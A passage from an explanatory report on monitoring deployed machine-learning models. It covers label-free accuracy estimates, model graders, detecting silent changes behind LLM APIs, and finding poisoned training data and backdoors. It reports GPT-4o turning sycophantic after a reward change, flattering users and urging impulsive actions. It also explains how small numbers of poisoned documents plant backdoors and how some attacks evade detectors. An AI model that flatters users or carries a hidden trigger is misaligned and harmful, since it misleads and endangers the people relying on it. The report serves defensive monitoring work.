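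Feedback could have raised these results as well as lowered them. The study counted a patient as septic only if there was organ dysfunction and a doctor had ordered both a body fluid culture and antibiotics. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and the false alarm is then recorded as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated accuracy. They are partly reassured because sepsis rates stayed at their historical level and the hospitals had already been using alarms from the old version. This is reasonable, but the rate could also have stayed stable because prevented cases and wrongly labelled ones cancelled each other out. The comparison between versions may also favour the new one, because it was triggering the alarms while the old one ran silently. Still, the new version performed better at every site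 and every threshold, so biased labels are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### Accuracy estimates without labels

Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. The simplest takes the highest class probability for each case, *qᵢ*, and averages it over *M* new cases:

Estimated accuracy = (1 ÷ *M*) × Σ *qᵢ*

If the model's average confidence is 0.85, its estimated accuracy is 85%. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so analysts first rescale the probabilities until average confidence matches the known accuracy on labelled baseline cases.

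Average thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced, replaces the average with a count. The analyst picks a threshold *t* so that

share of baseline cases with confidence below *t* = error rate on baseline cases

and then computes

estimated error rate now = share of new cases with confidence below *t*

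Suppose a model got 100 of 1,000 baseline cases wrong, and 100 of its answers had confidence below 0.70. If 180 of 1,000 new cases fall below 0.70, accuracy has dropped from 90% to an estimated 82%. Garg and colleagues found this method's estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on image and language benchmarks.

They also proved that no such method can work in general, because accuracy depends on both *P(x)* and *P(y | x)*, and unlabelled data reveal only *P(x)*. For example, a blood test might read high in 80% of infected patients and 20% of others. If 20% of patients are infected, a model that flags every high result is right 80% of the time. The share of high results then rises from 32% to 50%. If infections have become more common and the test behaves as before, half the patients are now infected and the model is still 80% accurate. If instead each result carries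 the same risk of infection as before, the model's accuracy falls to 72%, even though the unlabelled data are the same as in the first case.

With pure concept shift, as in the earlier example of the new bacterial strain, the estimate does not change. The estimate also fails when the model is confidently wrong. If a new scanner causes a model to misread 60 images with 97% confidence each, average thresholded confidence counts all 60 as correct.

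Accuracy is also misleading when a condition is rare. At 2% prevalence, a model that never predicts sepsis is 98% accurate, so hospitals need an estimate of sensitivity. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates each class separately, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. On classification tasks, it reports 43% less estimation error than the best earlier methods. The calibration is still based on old labelled data and has to hold for new data.

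A small calibration error can greatly change the estimated sensitivity. Suppose a model flags 100 patients with an average sepsis probability of 15% and leaves 900 with an average of 0.5%. The expected number of cases is 15 among the flagged and 4.5 among the rest, for an estimated sensitivity of 15 ÷ 19.5 = 77%. If the true risk among the rest is 1%, half a percentage point higher, there are 9 missed cases and sensitivity is 63%, 14 points below the estimate.

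Other methods reuse the labelled baseline cases. Importance weighting gives each case a weight equal to its current *P(x)* divided by its baseline *P(x)*, so cases that have become more common count for more. It assumes that *P(y | x)* is unchanged. Optimal transport pairs new cases with old ones and assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the true outcomes have not. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues tried both methods on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. They simulated a real fall in customers' activity, a failed database join that recorded zero activity for half the customers, and both together. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct.

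| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was excellent for one cause but worse than doing nothing for the other. When both changes happened together, assuming no change worked better than either method. The researchers propose using pipeline records, such as a log of failed joins, to establish what broke before estimating its effect. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, where they introduced the faults themselves.

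*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that uses disagreement between models as the warning sign and is designed to ignore harmless shifts in the data. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift. If an estimate made without labels shows low accuracy, that is therefore a good reason to check some cases by hand, but an estimate of high accuracy is weak evidence that a model is safe.

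### How many cases to label

The alternative is to pay experts for labels. Suppose a sepsis model should catch 90% of cases and a hospital wants to know if that has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The usual approximation for the number of septic patients needed is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

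where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution for the 5% and the 80%. If 2% of patients have sepsis, a random sample must contain about 69 ÷ 0.02 = 3,450 patients to include 69 cases. At ten minutes a chart, that is 575 hours of clinicians' time for a single check.

This calculation treats the 90% as a fixed requirement. Dolin and colleagues distinguish this kind of test from one that compares current performance with performance before deployment. If the earlier 90% is an estimate from a sample, the hospital needs about 157 septic patients from each period, or 7,850 random charts from each. Checking men and women separately would double the numbers again.

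Targeted sampling requires far fewer chart reviews. Suppose the tenth of patients who had both a culture and antibiotics includes 95% of sepsis cases. Prevalence in that group is 19%, so about 363 charts would yield 69 cases. But the sample excludes the other 5% of cases, which are likely to be unusual presentations that doctors missed too. If the model catches 90% of the cases in the group and none outside it, its true sensitivity is 85.5%, but the sample estimate will be about 90%. Selecting patients by the model's own alarms would be much worse, because a sample of flagged patients contains none of the cases the model missed and so always gives a sensitivity of 100%.

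A hospital can remove this bias by also sampling patients outside the group and weighting each chart by the number of patients it represents, but the weights make the estimate noisier. Suppose there are 1,000 patients in the group and 9,000 outside it, and the hospital reviews 400 charts from outside. Each of those charts represents 22.5 patients, so a single missed case among them would lower the estimated sensitivity from 90% to about 80%, a drop as large as the one the hospital was trying to detect. The hospital would need to review several hundred more charts from outside the group before it could trust the result.

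Dolin and colleagues favour active labelling, in which an algorithm chooses the cases whose labels would be most informative, often those on which the model is least certain. The raw error rate among the labelled cases is then too high, as it is when experts label the most unusual cases first, but they cite methods that choose cases this way and still control the false-alarm rate of a two-sample test. They present the approach as a direction for research and do not settle how to find the affected subgroups with few labels. Current practice is less advanced. In a review they cite by Muralidharan and colleagues, only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

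### Model graders

When a language model summarizes charts or drafts legal memos, there may be no later event that supplies a label, so someone has to read the answer and judge it. Many operators would like to use a model grader, a second language model that scores the first one's answers. The grader's score is a surrogate label, and its usefulness depends on how well it agrees with experts on the operator's own kind of material.

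Simple agreement is a poor measure of a grader when bad answers are rare. In the Kenyan study, physicians judged the advice harmful in 115 of 1,469 encounters, so a grader that approved everything would have agreed with them 92% of the time. A useful grader that caught 92 of the 115 harmful cases and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 1,354 would have agreed with them only slightly more often, 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be 0 for the first grader and about 0.64 for the second. An operator should therefore ask what share of harmful answers a grader catches and what share of good answers it flags. The operator should also ask how often two experts agree with each other, because a grader can hardly be expected to do better.

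With those two rates, *d* and *f*, an operator can correct the grader's count:

True share of harmful answers = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

The second grader flags 10.9% of answers, and the correction recovers the true rate of 7.8%. But the correction relies on the grader's error rates, which can change whenever the assistant or the grader does. Suppose a new version of the assistant makes twice as many harmful errors, and they are so plausible that the grader catches only half of them. The grader would flag about 12% of answers, and the old correction would give 9.4% when the true rate is 15.7%.

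Regular expert review of a random sample guards against this. The operator scores all answers with the grader, has experts score the sample, and uses the differences between the two sets of scores to adjust the total. In the Kenyan example, this would reduce the expert reading needed for a given precision by at most about 40%, even with a grader that agrees with physicians 94% of the time. Dolin and colleagues exclude language models from their statistical framework. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe had not settled how to balance automated monitoring against human validation.

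## Detecting changes in a model that someone else runs

An operator that rents a model, whether as an assistant or a grader, may not notice when the model changes. The operator's software sends each prompt over an application programming interface (API) and gets an answer back, and the developer or cloud host controls everything in between.

### What can change behind the interface

If the operator requests a model by its general name, the developer can point that name at a newer version. The host may also quantize the model, storing its weights (the numbers learned in training) less precisely to reduce running costs. A stricter safety filter could start blocking a pharmacist's questions about opioid doses. Faults in the hardware, or in the software that routes requests to servers, can degrade answers even when the weights are intact.

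The developer may also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

A drift monitor on live outputs might detect such changes, but it could not easily distinguish them from a change in the patients or clients. Sending the same prompts every time rules out that second explanation, so if the answers differ by more than chance, the service has changed.

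### Pinned versions and fixed prompts

The simplest precaution is to pin the version by requesting a particular dated release. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison notes that Anthropic, Claude's developer, has said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Pinning should therefore prevent surprise upgrades, but the software and hardware that run the weights can still change. Willison was writing about one such change, a botched software upgrade that degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

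Operators can check the rest with a fixed set of test prompts:

1. Write prompts that resemble the real work and have known answers. Duke could use invented charts with doses written out in prose. These contain no patient data, so the hospital can show them to anyone.
2. Collect several answers to each prompt as a baseline, and record the model version, system prompt and settings.
3. Send the same prompts on a schedule, through the same account and cloud host as the real traffic.
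4. Compare accuracy with the baseline, along with answer length, format and the share of refusals.
5. After an alarm, repeat the test and send the failed examples to the developer or host.

*ChatLog* (2023) describes an early attempt to track changes in ChatGPT by giving it questions from 21 benchmarks, some daily and some monthly. DailyBench, a public project run by volunteers, tested five models four times a day. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, though a hospital could easily afford that.

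### How many answers a test needs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one at random. The probability of picking token *i* is

*P(i)* = e^(*zᵢ* ÷ *T*) ÷ Σ e^(*zⱼ* ÷ *T*)

where *zᵢ* is the model's raw score for that token, the sum covers all possible tokens, and *T* is a setting called temperature. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the token with the highest score. At higher ones, the same prompt can produce a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday.

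Suppose a test has 100 prompts, of which the model always gets 80 right and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. Its average score is 90, but two runs on an unchanged model would differ by three points or more about 43% of the time. The operator would need about seven answers to each prompt on each date, or 700 per date, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of three points with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a much larger stored baseline, about four new answers per prompt would be enough.

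Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this noise, but Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that it checks the model's most likely answer, while users often receive random samples. Some randomness also remains, because a server processes many customers' requests together and the mix of requests slightly alters the arithmetic.

### ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known fixed-prompt comparison shows how the choice of prompts can mislead. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT, and asked them whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to reason step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, but in June it usually answered only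 yes or no, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. The study's first version tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. When the newsletter tried 500 composite numbers, it found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither was doing the calculation. The newsletter also objected to the coding test, which checked whether the model's output would run unedited. The June version failed because it added explanatory text around the code.

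Chen and colleagues' revised version uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's decline is still large. The disagreement probably comes from the different composites used in the two tests. The newsletter left out numbers with factors below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could often recognize those as composite by working through the steps. By June it had stopped writing the steps, a change in behavior that a different prompt might have reversed.

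The newsletter conceded that a change in a model's habits can break a product as badly as a loss of ability. It also noted that OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months, so an operator could not avoid the problem for long by pinning a version. But Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, so their results don't show whether a pinned model stays the same.

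### Comparing output distributions

Right-or-wrong scoring ignores most of what an answer contains. Gao and colleagues' method, Model Equality Testing, compares the full text of two sets of answers using maximum mean discrepancy, the test described earlier for old and new patients. It measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token or character. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization and watermarking, at a 5% false-alarm level.

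The test nearly always detected when an unrelated model had been substituted, but when both models came from Meta's Llama family, its detection rate was sometimes only about 75%. It was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in numerical precision.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a host serves a particular model) for four Llama models. They compared the endpoints' answers with those from the weights Meta had published and found that 11 endpoints gave a different distribution of answers. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that one of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, a host whose endpoints all passed.

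A difference in distribution can be harmless. On a coding benchmark, the measured distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. The method also needs a trustworthy reference. An operator that rents a closed model has no published weights to compare it with, so it must use earlier answers from the same interface. Any fault already present when those answers were collected becomes part of the baseline.

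*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Few hospitals would buy from such a reseller, but the same caution applies when testing a reputable cloud host.

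### Tracking token probabilities

Some interfaces return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the sampled token alone. An operator who has them can see almost directly that a token's probability has fallen from 50% to 45%, whereas detecting that change reliably from sampled tokens takes roughly 1,200 samples from before it and 1,200 from after.

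Chauvin and colleagues built a monitor on this principle:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. Repeat the request and average each token's log probability over the old requests and over the new ones.
3. Compute *S*, the average absolute difference between the old and new averages across all *n* tokens: *S* = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ |*oldᵢ* − *newᵢ*|.
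4. Get a p-value by shuffling the old and new requests, as with maximum mean discrepancy.

The paper compared the method with two others on five small open models, each in 58 altered versions. The AUC measures how well each method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones. The costs are calculated for one round of queries an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Queries in one round | AUC | Cost per year |
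|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | One prompt, one token of output | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 prompts, short answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, 50-token answers | 0.67 | $146 |

The log-probability method could detect a single step of further training. The comparison tested only extra training, random noise and deleted weights, so it does not show how well any of the methods detects a new system prompt or a safety filter.

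Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 involved models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and two across the four endpoints on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nobody confirmed any of the changes. The researchers contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those said it made changes regularly.

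The test prompt, the letter "x", discloses nothing confidential, which is an advantage for a high-trust operator. However, the method cannot identify the cause of a change, and it misses changes that don't affect the first token, such as a tendency to stop writing sooner. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through that gateway, although not through its own API. A provider could also recognise the test prompt and return stored values.

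### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Developers can run far more tests than their customers, but they have also missed serious changes. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

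OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company relied on the positive feedback from users and released the model. That feedback included the same kind of thumbs-up data that the update had added to training, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing that the model had learned to please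 users.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. It has since said that it will announce subtle updates too, and that it will let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

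An organisation whose staff used ChatGPT would therefore have gone through an update, a new system prompt and a rollback in less than a week. A test set of factual questions could easily have missed all three. A law firm could have caught the problem by submitting the same flawed contract twice, once with a note that the author was confident in it and once with a note that they had doubts, and checking whether the model's verdict changed with the note.

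### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the faults that the company found in the summer of 2025 to the systems that ran its models. The faults left the models' weights unchanged.

From 5 August, Anthropic misrouted about 0.8% of requests for its model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how it spread the load increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

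On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip began giving high probabilities to tokens that did not belong in the text. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

In late August, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed a workaround from December 2024 that it thought it no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper compiler bug that affected a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on unrelated details such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

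Customers began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. On 12 September, 38 days after the misrouting began, Anthropic announced in a status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

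Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. High-trust operators often insist on such limits, and they may also forbid staff to submit real conversations as feedback. A failed test on an invented chart avoids both restrictions, because staff can submit it and the developer can read it in full.

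Simple monitoring by customers might not have detected the misrouting either. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a test that sends one request an hour has only about an 18% chance of encountering it in a day. Exposure also depended on how customers reached the model. On Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults did not affect outside cloud platforms. A hospital that ran its tests through Anthropic's own API but sent its real work through Bedrock would have been testing a different service from the one it relied on.

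Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating feedback without sacrificing privacy.

### Later investigations

Complaints that a model has got worse do not always have a single cause. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated such complaints about its programming agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports several small faults but no conclusive large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Accuracy also fell when Codex repeatedly summarized a long conversation to make room for more. A new feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the specific hardware that had produced the answer.

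Anthropic had another quality problem in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes:

- On 4 March, it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April.
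- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic says that its API was unaffected, so a monitor that sent "x" to the API would have shown nothing wrong. A fixed set of single questions put to Claude Code would also have missed the deleted reasoning, because the deletion happened only in sessions that someone had left and resumed. An operator that uses an agent therefore needs some tests that run through the whole product and last as long as real work does.

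An operator's own logs can help reveal changes in a model. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, working independently of Anthropic, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited code to editing first. The postmortem does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she described closely match the faults Anthropic found. Because her evidence came from real work, a change in the tasks could have contributed to the shift. Fixed prompts avoid this ambiguity. Still, the order of tool calls revealed a problem that Anthropic's own tests had missed, and an operator can count tool calls without reading any conversation text.

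## Finding poisoned training data and backdoors

A fixed set of test prompts can show that a model has changed, but it will miss behaviour that the prompts don't trigger. Someone who corrupts the model's training data can plant such behaviour.

### How corrupted data gets in

An operator inherits whatever the developer's original training data contained, much of it from the public web. After that, a system in use can take in corrupted data by four main routes:

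- Periodic retraining: a bank that retrains its fraud model every month learns partly from payments that criminals chose to make.
- User feedback: developers train models on ratings such as the thumbs-up data behind OpenAI's sycophantic update, and any account holder can submit them.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples: a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its past contracts includes text that opposing parties wrote.
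- Downloads: *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that language-processing researchers tend to share their trained models and that clinical researchers often use them, so one corrupted model could reach many hospitals.

Poisoned retrieval stores do their damage without any training and need different checks.

### Why accuracy monitoring misses a backdoor

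Suppose an attacker can change the labels used to train a hospital's sepsis model. Random wrong labels would cause general degradation, making the model worse for everyone. Wrong labels for dialysis patients alone would cause a targeted error. The model would miss sepsis in that group, but its overall accuracy might barely change. With a backdoor, the model would work normally for all patients until a particular phrase appeared in the notes.

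The monitoring methods described so far can detect general degradation, and they can detect a targeted error if the hospital checks the right group. A backdoor is much harder to detect. If the trigger appears in one request per million and the model gets every such request wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.0001 percentage points. A hospital that labelled cases at random would need to label about three million for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger.

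Standard benchmarks have the same weakness. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and compared them with models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Average accuracy on four benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, shifted by up to 10 points for some backdoors. That shift could be a useful warning, but an operator that downloads a finished model has no clean version to compare it with.

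### How little poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

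The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These results undermine the idea that a huge training set dilutes poison until it is harmless, but they do not show that 250 web pages could make a hospital's assistant give dangerous advice. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more poisoned data. They also did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean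 data slowly weakened the backdoor.

Poisoning can also work without a trigger. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues (2025) put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a language model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

### Checking the data

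The easiest defence is to know where the data came from. A provenance record lists each file's source, the date it arrived and everyone who changed it. A signed dataset adds a cryptographic signature, which no longer matches if anyone alters a single character. Both techniques are well established, but a signature proves only that the data have not changed since someone signed them. If the dataset already contained a poisoned web page at that point, the signature will still be valid.

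The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on protecting AI data on 22 May 2025, jointly with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance names weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift as the main risks, and recommends controls for four phases of a system's life. The firm advises its clients to audit AI projects that are already running, which makes sense because a hospital, for example, cannot reconstruct a provenance record years later.

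An analyst who can't rely on the source of the data can look for poisoned examples in the data itself. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) derives an outlier score from a trained network's representation of each example, a list of numbers taken from one of the network's later layers. The network has learned to amplify anything that predicts the label, and a trigger predicts it very well, so the poisoned examples tend to lie far from the clean ones with the same label.

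Suppose a share *ε* of the examples with one label is poisoned, and let *Δ* be the difference between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. Along any direction *u* of length 1, the examples have

variance = (1 − *ε*) × clean variance + *ε* × poisoned variance + *ε*(1 − *ε*)(*Δ* · *u*)²

The last term is largest when *u* points along *Δ*. If the two groups are far enough apart, this term outweighs the others, so the direction of greatest variance, *v*, runs roughly from the clean group to the poisoned one. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, finds *v* without anyone knowing which examples are poisoned. Each example then gets the score

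*τᵢ* = ((*Rᵢ* − *R̄*) · *v*)²

where *Rᵢ* is its representation and *R̄* is the average for that label. For example, imagine that along *v* the clean examples centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the poisoned ones centre on 12, and 5% are poisoned. The overall average is 0.6. A typical clean example scores 0.6² = 0.36, an unusual one at 3 scores 5.8, and a typical poisoned one scores 11.4² ≈ 130.

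Tran and colleagues remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times the number they expect to be poisoned, and retrain the network. They tested this on small photographs, with 5,000 clean images per label and 250 or 500 poisoned images added to one label. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in their main results, and in the worst run it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the trigger worked barely more often than on a network trained without poisoned images.

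The method needs labels, the whole training set and a guess at how much of it is poisoned. It always removes some data, even when all of it is clean. If the analyst expects 250 poisoned images and there are none, it discards 375 clean ones for each label. A high score therefore does not prove that there was an attack.

Rare poison is a bigger problem. The proof guarantees separation when |*Δ*|² ≥ 6*σ*² ÷ *ε*, where *σ* is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. At 5% poison, the groups must be about 11 standard deviations apart. At 0.00016%, the share for Souly and colleagues' largest models, they must be about 1,900 standard deviations apart. The method may still work when this condition fails, but that is not a safe assumption for a web-sized dataset.

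An attacker can also keep the two groups close together. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers placed 100 of them among 800 images and set the spectral method to flag 135. In most of their tests it flagged none of the 100, even though they had specified which label to examine. The spectral method is still used on other kinds of data, including computer code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports backdoors in code models that worked every time when 1% of the training data was poisoned.

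Another approach measures each training example's influence on held-out cases, which are labelled cases kept out of training:

influence of an example = error on held-out cases without it − error with it

A strongly negative influence value means the training example makes the model worse. Retraining once per example would take far too long, so analysts approximate the result from the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the error. This requires access to the weights and the training data. Tran and colleagues point out that influence can expose poison that lowers general accuracy but does not directly apply to backdoors. Ordinary held-out cases contain no trigger, so the poisoned examples hardly affect the model's error on them. After an incident, an operator who has a triggered case can use influence to look for the training examples that taught the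 model to respond that way.

### Examining the model

An operator that downloads a model rarely gets its training data and has to examine the weights instead. Most methods try to reconstruct the trigger. Testing every possible trigger is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ triggers of five tokens.

Microsoft researchers published a way to shorten the search in February 2026. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored language models memorize their poisoned examples especially well and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner works in four steps:

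1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it write. Do this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. Place each candidate string before some ordinary prompts and measure how much attention the prompt pays to it, how random the output is and how probable the model's usual answer remains. With a real trigger, all three tend to be low.
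4. Take the ten candidates with the lowest combined scores and check whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. On the fixed-sentence test, it raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. Most of the misses happened because the trigger was not on the list of candidates or ranked outside the top ten.

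Many backdoors are imprecise, which helps the scanner because it need not recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly ignored phrases similar to the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to be precise.

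The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, but its last step depends on what the operator fears. The researchers used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a hospital worried about wrong doses would have to write its own test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model files, works best on fixed outputs and should be only one part of a wider defence. Duke could not run it on a model it rents. The Brussels hospital that hosts Qwen3-235B could try, but that model is about 17 times the size of the largest one tested.

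Hughes and colleagues tested a different case, in which the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to fear, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. The simplest method was the most successful. It inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. They instead found strings that made the model misbehave but were unrelated to the backdoor.

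This is probably a best case for the simple method, because the researchers included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted it in the position used in training. Even so, in one model 97% of random tokens produced the feared behaviour, so it meant nothing that the trigger ranked first. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easily set off is suspicious in itself. An operator would have good reason to reject it even if nobody had poisoned it.

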